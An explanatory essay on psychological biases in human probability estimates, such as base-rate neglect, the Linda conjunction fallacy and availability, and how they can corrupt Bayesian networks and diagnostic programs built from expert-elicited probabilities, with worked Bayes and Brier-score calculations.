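# Human biases in estimating probabilities and their effect on machine reasoning built from expert judgement

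## What is a probability judgement, and how can it be wrong?

A probability judgement is a person's estimate of how likely something is, expressed as a number between 0 and 1 or as a percentage. A doctor makes one when she tells a patient that a lump has a 20% chance of being malignant, and so does an engineer who puts the risk of a valve failing this year at one in a thousand. Psychologists have collected such estimates in experiments since the 1950s and have found the same errors in different people. These errors can affect diagnostic programs and risk models, because the people who build them often lack data for a quantity they need and ask an expert to estimate it. The program then uses the expert's estimate exactly as it would use a measured value.

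### Belief and frequency

"There is a 30% chance of rain" can be a claim about how often it rains on days like this one. The probability is then a frequency, the share of cases in some class in which the event happens. It can also be a report of how confident the speaker is, in which case the probability is a degree of belief. The Italian statistician Bruno de Finetti defined your degree of belief in an event as the price at which you would either buy or sell a ticket that pays 1 if the event happens and nothing if it doesn't.

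Anyone can count frequencies, but they work poorly as probabilities for events that happen only once. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Interpretations of Probability* (2002) calls this the problem of the single case. A coin that is tossed exactly once lands heads in either 0% or 100% of its tosses, however fair it is. A presidential election also happens only once, yet most people still want to say that a candidate had some middling chance of winning it. Degrees of belief cover such cases easily, but a person can hold any degree of belief, so something has to connect it to the world. The philosopher Frank Ramsey proposed frequency as that connection. If you habitually judge yellow toadstools to be unwholesome, your best degree of belief that the next one is unwholesome equals the proportion of yellow toadstools that actually are.

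Most of the numbers in this field fall between the two readings of probability, as belief and as frequency. For example, a cardiologist who says that a third of babies with a certain heart defect make a grunting noise is stating a belief about a frequency.

### Conditional probability and Bayes' rule

The conditional probability P(A|B) is the probability of A given that B holds. To get it, divide the probability that both happen by the probability of B:

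P(A|B) = P(A and B) / P(B)

The order of the events in a conditional probability matters. If a die has landed on an odd number, the probability that it shows a 1 is 1/3, but if it shows a 1, the probability that the number is odd is 1. People rarely confuse the two with dice, but they often do with medical tests. *Simple tools for understanding risks* describes the typical mistake of hearing that a woman with breast cancer has a 90% chance of a positive mammogram and concluding that a woman with a positive mammogram has a 90% chance of breast cancer.

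Bayes' rule gets from one to the other. It is simplest in odds, where the odds of something with probability p are p/(1 − p):

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are the odds of the hypothesis before the evidence is considered, and the posterior odds are the odds afterwards. The likelihood ratio is P(evidence | hypothesis true) divided by P(evidence | hypothesis false), or how many times as probable the evidence is if the hypothesis is true as it is if the hypothesis is false. The rule follows from the definition of conditional probability, because the probability of the evidence cancels when P(hypothesis true | evidence) is divided by P(hypothesis false | evidence).

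An example from *Overcoming Difficulties in Bayesian Reasoning* (Gigerenzer and Hoffrage, 1999) illustrates the rule. A disease (breast cancer in the paper) affects 1% of a population. A test comes back positive for 80% of people who have the disease and 10% of people who don't. If someone tests positive, how likely are they to have the disease?

The prior odds are 1 to 99. The likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.10 = 8. So the posterior odds are 8 to 99, which is a probability of 8/107, or about 7.5%. Counting people gives the same answer. Of 1,000 people, 10 have the disease and 8 of them test positive; of the 990 who are healthy, 99 test positive. So 8 of the 107 positive results come from sick people. The positive test raises the odds eightfold, but the disease is so rare that it remains unlikely. When Gigerenzer and Hoffrage gave the problem in percentages to half of a group of 48 experienced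 physicians, 8% of them, or about two people, came close to the right answer.

*Bayes' rule*, a page on the mathematics website Arbital, gives the same rule in logarithms, which turn the multiplication into addition. On this log-odds scale, a piece of evidence adds the same amount whatever the starting odds. A second positive result from an equally good test would add that amount again and bring the odds to 64 to 99, or 39%, provided the two tests don't tend to go wrong on the same people.

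### The example as a Bayesian network

A Bayesian network is a diagram of variables, with arrows for direct dependencies and a table of probabilities attached to each variable. From these a program works out the posterior probability of whatever the user wants to know. The disease example needs two variables and one arrow, Disease → Test. Disease has no arrow coming into it, so its table holds only the base rate, that is, how common the disease is before anyone takes a test:

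| Disease present | Disease absent |
|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 |

Test depends on Disease. Its conditional probability table has one row for each state Disease can be in:

| | Test positive | Test negative |
|---|---|---|
| Disease present | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Disease absent | 0.10 | 0.90 |

Each row has to add up to 1, so an expert would supply only three of the six numbers here: 0.01, 0.80 and 0.10. In the medical terms used in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bayes' Theorem*, 0.01 is the prevalence of the disease, 0.80 is the sensitivity of the test, and 0.10 is 1 minus its specificity of 0.90. The program computes the probability of disease after a positive test, so the expert doesn't have to estimate it. For a negative test, the program computes 2/893, or about 0.2%.

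Gigerenzer and Hoffrage warn against treating the sensitivity of 0.80 as a fixed property of the test and changing only the base rate for a new group of patients. Younger women have fewer breast cancers, and mammography misses more of the ones they do have, so both the base rate and the sensitivity are lower for them. An expert who gives a sensitivity has some population in mind, whether or not she mentions it.

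Elicitation is a structured procedure for getting such numbers from an expert. Real networks need far more than three. *Assessment, criticism and improvement of imprecise subjective probabilities* (Spiegelhalter, Franklin and Bull, 2013), which dates from 1989 and went online later, describes a pilot study for a program to help diagnose heart disease in newborn babies over the telephone. It covered 27 diseases and 24 questions, each with two to five possible answers. Three paediatric cardiologists had to agree on 999 probabilities, and the full network would need many more. The cardiologists gave ranges, such as 30 to 40% for grunting in babies with an underdeveloped left heart, and the researchers used the midpoints.

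### Incoherence, poor calibration, inaccuracy

A set of probabilities is incoherent if it violates the rules of probability. The physician who accepts the 1%, the 80% and the 10% and then answers "80%" is incoherent, because no population could have all four of those properties. De Finetti's bets show that incoherence can guarantee a loss. Suppose you give two mutually exclusive events a probability of 0.3 each, but give a probability of 0.5 to one or the other happening. A bettor can sell you tickets on the separate events for 0.6 in total and buy from you, for 0.5, a ticket on either happening. The payouts cancel whatever happens, so you lose 0.1.

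A machine can easily repair some incoherence. For babies with aortic stenosis, a narrowing at the outlet of the heart, the cardiologists' midpoints for the main problem were 92.5% for heart failure, 4.5% for a heart murmur without symptoms, and zero for everything else. These add up to 97%, so Spiegelhalter and colleagues scaled them up to 95.4% and 4.6%.

The repaired numbers are coherent but may still be badly wrong. One of the zeros was for cyanosis, a bluish colour of the skin, yet of the four babies with aortic stenosis who later came in, one had cyanosis as the main problem. This is weak evidence, because four babies are very few and the cardiologists had been thinking of what a specialist would see at the hospital, whereas the reports came by telephone. Still, checking that the probabilities add up could not have revealed such an error. *Judgment under Uncertainty* (Tversky and Kahneman,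 1974) makes the same point with a gambler who thinks tails grows more likely after every run of heads. His probabilities can be perfectly consistent with one another and still conflict with his belief that earlier tosses don't affect later ones, and there is no simple formal test for that kind of conflict.

Someone is well calibrated if things she gives a 70% chance happen about 70% of the time. Checking this takes many judgements. The cardiologists gave a probability between 41% and 50% to 297 possible findings, and 131 of these (44%) turned up, which is very good calibration.

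A person can be well calibrated and still not know much. A doctor who tells everyone in the example population that they have a 1% chance of the disease is right about the frequency, but her estimates don't help tell the sick from the healthy. Inaccuracy here means the distance between the stated probability and the outcome, which counts as 1 if the event happened and 0 if it didn't. Poor calibration adds to this distance, and so does failing to tell one case from another.

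### The Brier score

The usual measure of that distance comes from weather forecasting. Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed taking the difference between each forecast and the outcome, squaring it and averaging the squares. Low scores are good. For yes-or-no events the common version runs from 0 to 1. (Brier himself added up the squares for "rain" and "no rain", which doubles everything.)

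Suppose it rains on three days out of ten, and three forecasters each give a probability of rain for every day. The first says 30% every day. The second identifies five days when rain is a real possibility, including all three wet days, and says 60% for those and 0% for the rest. The third identifies the same five days but says 90% instead of 60%.

| Forecasts | Calculation | Brier score |
|---|---|---|
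| 30% every day | (3 × 0.7² + 7 × 0.3²) / 10 | 0.21 |
| 60% on five days, 0% on five | (3 × 0.4² + 2 × 0.6²) / 10 | 0.12 |
| 90% on five days, 0% on five | (3 × 0.1² + 2 × 0.9²) / 10 | 0.165 |

The forecasters who say 30% and 60% are both perfectly calibrated, and the gap of 0.09 between them is the value of being able to tell days apart. The one who says 90% can tell them apart just as well and loses 0.045 through overconfidence. MacKay (2025), in *Who has the best probabilities?*, sets out the general formula behind this. The score equals the unavoidable uncertainty of the events, minus a term for telling cases apart, plus a term for miscalibration. (He reverses the signs, so that high scores are good.)

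Brier wanted a score that forecasters could not play. He complained of "hedging", by which he meant forecasting whatever the scoring system rewards instead of what one thinks will happen. His score prevents this because it is proper: as Gneiting and Raftery (2005), in *Strictly Proper Scoring Rules, Prediction, and Estimation*, define the term, forecasters get their best expected score by stating the probabilities they believe. The algebra is short. If a forecaster believes the chance of rain is p and announces q, the penalty she should expect is

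p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = p(1 − p) + (q − p)²

Her forecast q does not affect p(1 − p), and (q − p)² is zero only when q equals p, so her average penalty is lowest when she announces what she believes. If she believes 70%, her average penalty is 0.21 for announcing 70% and 0.30 for announcing 100%. If the penalty were the absolute difference between forecast and outcome, without squaring, it would average 0.42 for announcing 70% and only 0.30 for announcing 100%, so she would do best to exaggerate. Spiegelhalter and colleagues note that at least one earlier study had used that score.

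The score also penalizes incoherence. Someone who gives 60% to rain and 60% to no rain scores 0.4² + 0.6² = 0.52 on Brier's original scale, whether or not it rains. Giving 50% to each would earn a better score, 0.50, in either case. De Finetti proved more generally that for any incoherent set of probabilities, there is a coherent set that is closer to the truth whatever happens. The philosopher James M. Joyce later extended this theorem to a wide class of measures of distance from the truth.

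A proper scoring rule encourages people to report their beliefs honestly only if their reward is proportional to their score. A prize for first place removes this incentive. MacKay recalls leading his mathematics department's football forecasting tournament with a few games to go, and submitting more cautious probabilities than he had calculated to protect his lead. Even when a proper score encourages honest reporting, it does not improve the beliefs being reported. Tversky and Kahneman report that people still stated ranges that were too narrow when such scores were used.

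### From the intuitive statistician to heuristics and biases

Ward Edwards founded the experimental study of these judgements in the 1950s and 1960s, and his view of people was fairly favourable. *How Experimental Methods Shaped Views on Human Competence and Rationality* (Lejarraga and Hertwig, 2021) describes his typical experiment. Participants know that one bag of poker chips is 70% red and another is 70% blue. The experimenter picks a bag by coin toss and draws twelve chips from it. After each draw, participants estimate the probability that it is the mostly red bag. By Bayes' rule, each red chip multiplies the odds that it is by 7/3 and each blue chip divides them by 7/3, so eight red and four blue chips give odds of about 30 to 1. People adjusted their estimates in the right direction but not far enough, which Edwards called conservatism. In 1967 Cameron Peterson and Lee Roy Beach,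 who called the human reasoner an "intuitive statistician", reviewed more than 160 experiments and concluded that probability theory was a sound basis for models of how people reason.

Amos Tversky had worked in Edwards's laboratory. When he presented this research at a seminar in Jerusalem, his host Daniel Kahneman did not believe it; "I knew I was a lousy intuitive statistician", he said later. The two published a series of papers between 1971 and 1973, declaring in one that man "is not Bayesian at all", and brought the work together in *Science* in 1974. They proposed that people rely on heuristics, mental shortcuts that replace a hard judgement with an easier one, such as how well a case fits a stereotype or how readily examples come to mind. They compared this to eyesight. People judge distance partly by how sharp an object looks, which usually works well but makes objects seem too far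 away in haze. An error that tends in one direction like this is a bias. Random scatter is a milder problem for anyone collecting estimates, because it shrinks when you average over enough people, while a bias that they all share stays in the average.

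## Why do people neglect base rates and prefer detailed stories?

Kahneman and Tversky used the name representativeness for a heuristic in which people estimate the probability that A belongs to B by judging how much A resembles B. In their example, Steve is shy, tidy, helpful and fond of detail. He sounds like a librarian, so people think he probably is one. But there are far more farmers than librarians, and Steve would resemble a librarian just as much if there were only ten librarians in the country.

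Judging how common something is by how typical it seems often works, because typical things tend to be common, but it fails when something is typical but rare. Tversky and Kahneman (1983), in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning*, asked 105 people which was more representative of a Hollywood actress, divorcing more than four times or voting Democratic, and 65% chose the divorces. They asked 102 others which was true of more actresses, and 83% said voting Democratic. Repeated divorce seems typical of actresses because people believe it is much rarer among other women, even though they don't think most actresses do it. Economists later found a similar effect in memory when they showed people two groups of images. When they made a colour rarer in one group, people recalled it as more common in the other.

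### Engineers and lawyers

The best-known test of whether people use base rates is in Kahneman and Tversky's *On the Psychology of Prediction* (1973). They told 85 people that psychologists had written short descriptions of 30 engineers and 70 lawyers, and told another 86 that there were 70 engineers and 30 lawyers. Everyone then read the same five descriptions, supposedly drawn at random from the 100, and estimated the probability that each man was an engineer. One description was of Jack, a careful, conservative father of four who spends his free time on carpentry, sailing and mathematical puzzles.

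Nobody knows the right probability for Jack, because nobody knows how many engineers and how many lawyers fit his description. But Bayes' rule still determines how far apart the two groups of participants should be. If R is the likelihood ratio of the description, then

(odds with 70 engineers) / (odds with 30 engineers) = (70/30 × R) / (30/70 × R) = (7/3)² ≈ 5.44

R cancels, so the odds should differ by a factor of 5.44 for every description, however informative. If people in the 30-engineer group give a man a 50% chance of being an engineer, people in the 70-engineer group should give him about 84%. The averages over the five descriptions were 50% and 55%. This difference is statistically significant, but on the log-odds scale it is only about an eighth of what Bayes' rule requires.

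Kahneman and Tversky wrote one description to give no hint of the man's profession. Dick is 30, married without children, able, motivated and popular with his colleagues. The two groups should therefore have answered with their base rates, 30% and 70%, but the median answer was 50% in both. The same people correctly answered 30% and 70% for a man they knew nothing about, so the worthless description led them to drop the base rate.

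Another experiment in the same paper makes it unlikely that the participants neglected base rates only because they trusted the descriptions too much. Kahneman and Tversky gave 114 psychology graduate students a sketch of Tom W., an orderly, unsociable student with a taste for science fiction, and asked them to rank nine fields by how likely he was to be studying each. More than 95% ranked computer science above humanities and education, although a separate group had estimated that 7% of graduate students were in computer science and 20% in humanities and education. The average ranking by probability had a correlation of 0.97 with another group's ranking of the fields by how much Tom resembled the typical student in each.

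The sketch came from projective tests, in which a psychologist interprets a person's responses to ambiguous material. The graduate students had little faith in these tests and thought that predictions based on them would pick the right field only 23% of the time. Evidence that weak should leave the answer close to the base rates. In a follow-up, Kahneman and Tversky told some people that predictions from descriptions like these were right 55% of the time, and others that they were right 27% of the time. Those who heard the lower figure were less confident in their first choice (0.56 on average, against 0.70), but their rankings were no closer to the base rates.

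People make the same mistake when they predict quantities. Tversky and Kahneman describe a study in which people read about a student teacher's practice lesson. Some rated the lesson on a percentile scale, and others predicted how good the teacher would be five years later. Both groups gave the same numbers. The predictions should have been much closer to the average, because one lesson is poor evidence about a career.

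### Small samples

A small sample can resemble its population as closely as a large one can, so people who judge by resemblance tend to ignore sample size. Tversky and Kahneman told undergraduates about a town with two hospitals, where about 45 babies are born each day in the larger and about 15 in the smaller. They asked which hospital would have more days in a year on which over 60% of the babies were boys. Of the students, 21 chose the larger hospital, 21 correctly chose the smaller, and 53 said the two would be about the same.

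The answer is the smaller hospital, because small samples tend to stray further from 50%. If each birth is equally likely to be a boy or a girl, the smaller hospital should have about 55 such days a year and the larger about 25. *Tversky and Kahneman's Cognitive Illusions*, a study of who can solve these problems, quotes the mathematician Jacob Bernoulli's claim that "even the stupidest man knows" the underlying law of large numbers by instinct.

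Sample size also matters when you work backwards from a sample to its source. Suppose that two thirds of the balls in an urn are one colour and one third are another. One person draws 5 balls and gets 4 red and 1 white; another draws 20 and gets 12 red and 8 white. Most people think the first has better evidence that the urn is mostly red, because 80% is more impressive than 60%. But each red ball doubles the odds and each white ball halves them, so only the surplus of red balls counts. A surplus of three gives odds of 8 to 1, and a surplus of four gives 16 to 1. (People's odds in such problems are also too cautious, which is the conservatism Edwards had found.)

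Experts make this mistake too. Tversky and Kahneman found that experienced research psychologists put too much faith in small samples and expected their results to replicate far more often than they would. More mathematics training doesn't seem to help much with the hospital problem either. *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?* compared people at five levels of training, from introductory students to academics, and found no significant difference, though all five groups did better than the original result of about 20% correct.

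### Linda

People can dispute the right answer to a base-rate problem. The factor of 5.44, for example, is right only if the descriptions were drawn at random. Tversky and Kahneman therefore looked for an answer that would be wrong under any assumptions, and found one using a question about a woman called Linda. She is 31, single, outspoken and very bright. She studied philosophy, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination and social justice and took part in anti-nuclear demonstrations. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 undergraduates whether it is more probable that Linda is a bank teller, or that she is a bank teller and active in the feminist movement, and 85% chose the second.

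Every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, so

P(bank teller) = P(bank teller and feminist) + P(bank teller and not feminist)

The last term can't be negative, so the probability of "bank teller" is at least as high as that of "bank teller and feminist". In general, two things together are never more probable than either one alone, which is called the conjunction rule. Probabilities that break this rule are incoherent whatever the facts about Linda. Suppose someone gives 30% to "bank teller" and 40% to "bank teller and feminist", and will trade tickets at those prices. You buy the first ticket from her for 0.30 and sell her the second for 0.40. You are 0.10 ahead and can't lose it, because your ticket pays out whenever hers does.

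Representativeness explains the error well. When 88 other students ranked the statements by how much Linda resembled the typical member of each class, 85% put feminists first, feminist bank tellers second and bank tellers last. Adding feminism makes the description fit her better, even though it narrows the group she must belong to. When Tversky and Kahneman left out the sketch and described Linda only as a 31-year-old woman, almost everyone followed the conjunction rule.

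In the first version of the experiment, the two statements appeared in a list of eight, where people could easily miss the connection between them. Even so, Tversky and Kahneman were surprised that 85% of doctoral students in decision science, who had taken advanced courses in probability, ranked the feminist bank teller above the bank teller. They then tried what they called "increasingly desperate manipulations" to make the connection obvious.

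| Version of the question | Participants | Broke the conjunction rule |
|---|---|---|
| Choose the more probable of the two statements | 142 undergraduates | 85% |
| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 119 undergraduates | 82% |
| The same, with "bank teller whether or not she is active in the feminist movement" | 75 undergraduates | 57% |
| Choose which statement to bet on for $10 | 60 undergraduates | 56% |
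| Rate the probability of each from 1 to 9 | 64 graduate students with several statistics courses | 36% |

The "whether or not" version addresses one of several objections to the wording, that people took "bank teller" to mean "bank teller who is not a feminist". With this version the error rate fell from 82% to 57%, but this may not mean that more people saw the logic. Merely mentioning feminism seems to have made the statement fit Linda better. When separate groups rated the statements, the plain "bank teller" averaged 3.3 out of 9 and the "whether or not" version 3.9, although the two mean the same thing.

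Tversky and Kahneman also showed 58 students the right argument, that every feminist bank teller is a bank teller, alongside an argument from resemblance, that Linda is more like a feminist than like a bank teller. The argument from resemblance was more convincing to 65% of them. In later discussions, most people without statistical training accepted the rule and didn't try to defend their answers, and one said, "I thought you only asked for my opinion."

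Doctors make the same error when they judge medical cases. Tversky and Kahneman gave 103 internists short case histories, such as one of a woman with a blood clot in her lungs, and asked them to rank possible symptoms by probability. One option was partial paralysis, which is very unusual in such a patient. Another combined it with a typical symptom, shortness of breath. Across problems of this kind, an average of 91% of the answers ranked the pair of symptoms above the unusual symptom alone. The doctors had understood the question. Of the 62 who were asked, 60 said they had assumed that the patient could have other symptoms besides the one listed.

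It also doesn't depend on the words "and" and "probable". In another experiment, students were told that a die with four green faces and two red ones would be rolled 20 times. They could win $25 if the sequence they chose came up somewhere in the rolls. Two of the choices were RGRRR and GRGRRR. The second is the first with an extra G in front, so it can't appear unless the first does. It also has a larger share of green, which makes it look more like the die. Of 125 students who played for real money, 65% chose the second sequence. This time, though, when another group saw an argument for each sequence, 76% preferred the valid argument.

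### Causes and detailed stories

A detail can also make an outcome seem more likely by offering a cause for it. Tversky and Kahneman told students that a Mr F. had been picked at random from a health survey of adult men, and 58% wrongly thought it more probable that he was over 55 and had had a heart attack than that he had had a heart attack. In a second version, the man over 55 was an unrelated Mr G., whose age could not explain Mr F.'s heart attack, and the error rate fell to 29%.

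A motive can have the same effect in a criminal investigation. Students read about Mr P., a secretive importer with a conviction for smuggling, and ranked several accusations by probability. In one group, 23% ranked the accusation that he had killed an employee above the accusation that he was a drug addict. In another group, the first accusation was changed to say that he had killed an employee to stop him from talking to the police, and 50% ranked it above drug addiction. The version with a motive makes a better story, but the version without one covers more possibilities, because he might have killed the employee for some other reason.

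Professional forecasters made this mistake too. In July 1982, Tversky and Kahneman asked participants at a forecasting congress in Istanbul about the coming year. Some estimated the probability that the United States and the Soviet Union would completely suspend diplomatic relations, and their average (a geometric mean) was 0.14%. Others estimated the probability that the Soviet Union would invade Poland and that US-Soviet relations would be suspended. Their average was 0.47%, more than three times as high. Each forecaster saw only one version, so none contradicted himself. This makes the result more worrying for anyone who collects estimates, because an expert who gets a single detailed scenario has nothing to compare it with.

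Whether people use a base rate also depends on whether it looks like a cause. *Evidential Impact of Base Rates* (Tversky and Kahneman, 1981) studies this with the taxicab problem, the standard example. A cab was involved in a hit-and-run at night in a city where 85% of the cabs are Green and 15% are Blue. A witness says the cab was Blue, and tests show that she identifies each colour correctly 80% of the time. What is the probability that the cab was Blue?

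The prior odds are 15 to 85, and the likelihood ratio is 0.80/0.20 = 4. The posterior odds are 60 to 85, or a probability of about 41%, so the cab was more likely Green despite the witness. But Sherry reports in *Bayes's Theorem and Reliability* that most people say about 80%, which is the reliability of the witness.

In another version, the two companies are the same size, but Green cabs are involved in 85% of accidents. The calculation is the same, yet people's answers move closer to the one Bayes' rule gives, because the accident figures suggest a cause. If Green drivers have most of the accidents, they are probably careless, which would explain this accident. The number of cabs on the road doesn't seem to explain anything, so people leave it out. People therefore include causal base rates in their story of what happened but neglect incidental ones, which only describe the mix of cases.

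### Cause to effect and back

The 80% answer to the taxicab problem is P(witness says Blue | cab is Blue), but the question was about P(cab is Blue | witness says Blue). The physician who says that someone with a positive test has an 80% chance of having the disease makes the same mistake, which psychologists call confusion of the inverse. In court, people make it when they take "only 1% of innocent people would match this blood sample" to mean "there is only a 1% chance that he is innocent". But if 10,000 innocent people could have left the blood, about 100 of them would match.

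The definition of conditional probability shows how the two are related:

P(A|B) / P(B|A) = P(A) / P(B)

If A and B are equally common, P(A|B) must equal P(B|A). For example, if blue eyes are as common among mothers as among daughters, a mother's blue eyes are as good a sign that her daughter has blue eyes as the daughter's are that her mother does. It doesn't feel that way, because mothers pass on their eye colour to daughters and not the reverse. In a 1980 paper, Tversky and Kahneman found that people prefer to reason from cause to effect, and that the strength of a causal link sways the conditional probabilities they state. As a result, people may judge A to be more probable than B and yet judge P(A|B) to be lower than P(B|A), which violates Bayes' rule.

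Tversky and Kahneman accept that confusion of the inverse is a plausible explanation for the Linda answers too, but they have an example it doesn't explain. The share of feminist bank tellers who fit Linda's description may well be higher than the share of all bank tellers who do, so someone comparing those shares would break no rule of probability. In October 1980, they asked 93 people to suppose that the tennis champion Björn Borg would reach the next Wimbledon final. 72% thought he was more likely to lose the first set and win the match than to lose the first set. The inverse question would be how likely Borg was to reach the final given how the final went, and nobody would have been answering that.

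The heart attack problem tests this more directly. Tversky and Kahneman asked 147 students what percentage of the men in a survey had had a heart attack, and what percentage were over 55 and had had one. Of the students, 65% gave the second a higher figure. If they had been estimating the percentage of men over 55 who had had a heart attack, their answers should have matched those of people asked that question. But they averaged 45%, while people asked that question averaged 59%. Tversky and Kahneman think the conditional probability pulls the estimate up without replacing it. They also found that the share of people making the error fell to 31% when people first estimated how many of the men were over 55, and to 25% when the questions were about 100 men instead of percentages.

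For an expert filling in a Bayesian network, confusing the two directions of a conditional probability is a bigger danger than neglecting the base rate. The program applies the base rate, so she can neglect it in her own diagnoses and still supply a good table, as long as the base rate she enters is sound. But when the table calls for the share of sick people who test positive, she may enter the share of people testing positive who are sick. Both are numbers between 0 and 1, so the program can't detect the error.

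### How much neglect is left?

Other researchers have reproduced most of these findings. In a preregistered replication, for which the researchers fixed their plans in advance, 623 people answered nine problems from Kahneman and Tversky's 1972 paper on representativeness. Eight of the nine results matched the originals.

One problem from that paper compares two birth orders in families with six children, GBGBBG and BGBBBB. The two are equally likely, but 82% of the original participants got this wrong, and most people find the first order more typical. However, participants were told that 72 families had the first order and then estimated the number with the second, so a general tendency to guess low would have produced the same result. In *Does mathematics training lead to better logical thinking and reasoning?*, far more than 18% of people with mathematical training answered correctly,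 so the size of the effect depends on who is answering.

Linda's case is similar. Cheng, Fong and colleagues tested 1,032 people on two character sketches and found the conjunction effect for Linda but not for a man called James. So the effect is real, but it doesn't appear with every sketch.

*Probability errors in adults' and children's decision-making* (Marshall and Meins, 2026) tests whether representativeness causes these errors by comparing character sketches with a game of chance. A single player wins by drawing a blue chip from her bag, and a team of two wins only if both members draw one. A single player with 2 blue chips out of 10 wins 20% of the time, while a team whose members have 2 and 8 blue chips out of 10 wins 0.2 × 0.8 = 16% of the time. In earlier work by other researchers, 29% of adults wrongly picked the team when the single player was unlikely to win, and 9% did so when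 she was likely to win.

In all three of Marshall and Meins's studies, adults who made more errors in the game also made more errors with the character sketches, which suggests that the errors share a cause. But when participants in the third study had to think aloud, they made fewer errors with the sketches and no fewer in the game. If quick judgement by resemblance explained all the errors, I would expect both to improve, so something else probably contributes to the errors in the game.

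How far people neglect base rates is more contested. Thompson and Schumann (1987), who studied statistical evidence in criminal trials, summarized earlier research as showing that people often ignore base rates or give them too little weight. Koehler (1996), in *The base rate fallacy reconsidered*, disputed the claim that people often ignore them. After reviewing the literature, including the engineers and lawyers research, he concluded that people almost always use base rates, but how much depends on the task. People give base rates more weight when they have learned them from experience or can think of them as counts of cases, and when the base rates are reliable and more informative than the description.

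The original data support Koehler on this point, since the averages of 50% and 55% show that people took some notice of the number of engineers. Kahneman and Tversky reported this in 1973 and called the effect minimal, but in their 1974 article they wrote only that the two groups had given essentially the same judgements. Still, someone who moves from 50% to 55% when she should move to 84% is making a large error, whether or not you call it neglect. *Throwing out the baby with the bathwater?* (1996), a published reply to Koehler, finds his critique persuasive but possibly overstated, and defends laboratory experiments and the use of Bayes' rule as a standard.

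Koehler's conditions give some reason to expect experts to use base rates more in their own field than students do when reading about strangers. A doctor who has seen thousands of patients has learned from experience which diseases are common, and people are among the most likely to use base rates when they have learned them this way. The physicians who did badly on the breast cancer problem were given the 1% base rate as a written percentage. But experience didn't stop the internists from ranking two symptoms together as more probable than one of them alone, even though they were judging the kind of case they treat.

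## How do memory, starting numbers and wording change an estimate?

A doctor who estimates from experience how common a disease is has to rely on her memory. She can't recall every case, so she may judge by how easily examples come to mind. Tversky and Kahneman called this the availability heuristic. Someone might likewise estimate the local divorce rate by thinking of couples they know who have divorced. The heuristic often works, because common things are usually easier to recall than rare ones. But an example can also be easy to recall because it is recent, dramatic or famous, and then the estimate comes out too high.

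### Letters and famous names

People can tell how easy it would be to recall examples without recalling them. Tversky and Kahneman (1973), in *Availability*, gave 28 people seven seconds to guess how many flowers, Russian novelists or members of some other category they could name in two minutes. Across 16 categories, the average guess correlated at 0.93 with the average number people named when they tried.

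In the best-known experiment in that paper, 152 people judged whether each of five consonants (K, L, N, R and V) is more common as the first or the third letter of English words. All five are more common in third place, and K is about twice as common there. But 105 of the people chose first place for most of the letters, and the median estimate for every letter was that it was twice as common in first place. Tversky and Kahneman suggested that people made this mistake because words that start with K, for example, are easier to think of than words with K in third place.

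This experiment is in almost every textbook on cognitive psychology, but it is weaker evidence than it looks. Most English consonants (12 of 20) are more common as the first letter of a word than as the third, and Tversky and Kahneman tested only five consonants, all of them exceptions. Someone who knew only the general pattern would get all five wrong without trying to think of any words.

Sedlmeier, Hertwig and Gigerenzer (1998), in *Are Judgments of the Positional Frequencies of Letters Systematically Biased*, ran a similar experiment in German with a wider range of letters, comparing first place with second. When asked to think of words, students typically came up with at least as many with a given letter in first place as in second, so availability predicts that people will favour first place for every letter. But in three studies with 581 students, the judgements mostly followed the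 true frequencies. For example, C, R and N are much more common in second place in German, and the students didn't judge them to be more common in first. Their main error was to overestimate low percentages and underestimate high ones.

Tversky and Kahneman's experiment with famous names is more convincing, because they measured recall as well as judgement. People listened to a list of 39 names. On some lists, 19 were very famous women, such as Elizabeth Taylor, and 20 were less famous men, such as William Fulbright; on others, the men were the famous ones. When one group wrote down the names they could remember, they averaged 12.3 famous ones and only 8.4 of the others. Another 99 people judged whether their list had more men or more women, and 80 wrongly chose the sex with the famous names.

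Memory can also mislead people about which things go together. In experiments, Loren and Jean Chapman showed people drawings by imaginary mental patients, each with a diagnosis, and later asked them to estimate how often each diagnosis had appeared with each feature of the drawings. People greatly overestimated how often suspicious patients had drawn peculiar eyes, even when those patients had drawn them less often than others. Tversky and Kahneman's explanation is that suspicion makes people think of eyes, and they take this strong association as a sign that they have often seen the two together. An expert who estimates how often a disease causes a symptom could make the same mistake.

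When people can't remember any cases of an event, they may judge how likely it is by how easily they can imagine some. Tversky and Kahneman asked how many different committees could be formed from ten people. The median estimate was 70 for committees of two and 20 for committees of eight. The right answer is the same for both, 45, because every choice of two members leaves out a group of eight. But small committees are easier to picture. A risk assessor who has to imagine how an expedition could go wrong may therefore overestimate the dangers that are easy to picture and miss others.

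### Causes of death

Lichtenstein, Slovic and colleagues (1978), in *Judged Frequency of Lethal Events*, studied how people judge real risks. They told 40 people that motor vehicle accidents killed 50,000 Americans a year, and asked them to estimate the number of deaths from 40 other causes. These are some of the average answers (geometric means, leaving out one person whose numbers were impossibly high):

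| Cause | Actual deaths per year | Average estimate |
|---|---|---|
| Botulism | 2 | 379 |
| Tornadoes | 90 | 688 |
| Asthma | 1,886 | 769 |
| Homicide | 18,860 | 8,441 |
| Diabetes | 38,950 | 2,138 |
| Stroke | 209,100 | 10,668 |
| Heart disease | 738,000 | 25,900 |

People generally overestimated deaths from rare causes and underestimated deaths from common ones, much as Sedlmeier and colleagues' students did with letters. This can happen without availability, because anyone who is unsure how the causes differ will give numbers that are too similar. But that uncertainty can't explain why people put some causes in the wrong order. Diabetes killed twice as many people as homicide, yet the average estimate for homicide was four times the average for diabetes.

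People probably misjudge how common some causes of death are because of what they read in the news. In 184 days of the local newspaper, Lichtenstein and colleagues counted 278 deaths from homicide, 29 from suicide and none from diabetes, although suicide was more common than homicide. *Facts vs. Fears* (Slovic, Fischhoff and Lichtenstein, 1980) describes a follow-up that added a newspaper from the opposite coast. People's estimates correlated with the number of deaths the two papers reported, at 0.89 and 0.85, even after controlling for how common each cause was. Slovic and colleagues add that people's beliefs could also influence coverage, since editors may cover what their readers already think is important.

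People can misjudge probabilities because their memory is biased or because their experience is a biased sample. In the famous-names experiment, everyone heard all 39 names, so the error came from memory. But a newspaper reader who remembered every article perfectly would still think homicide was far more common than suicide, because newspaper coverage is a biased sample of deaths. Slovic and colleagues give the example of bad drivers, who conclude that they are safe because they make trip after trip without an accident. Both problems probably affect estimates of causes of death, since a murder is also more memorable than a death from diabetes.

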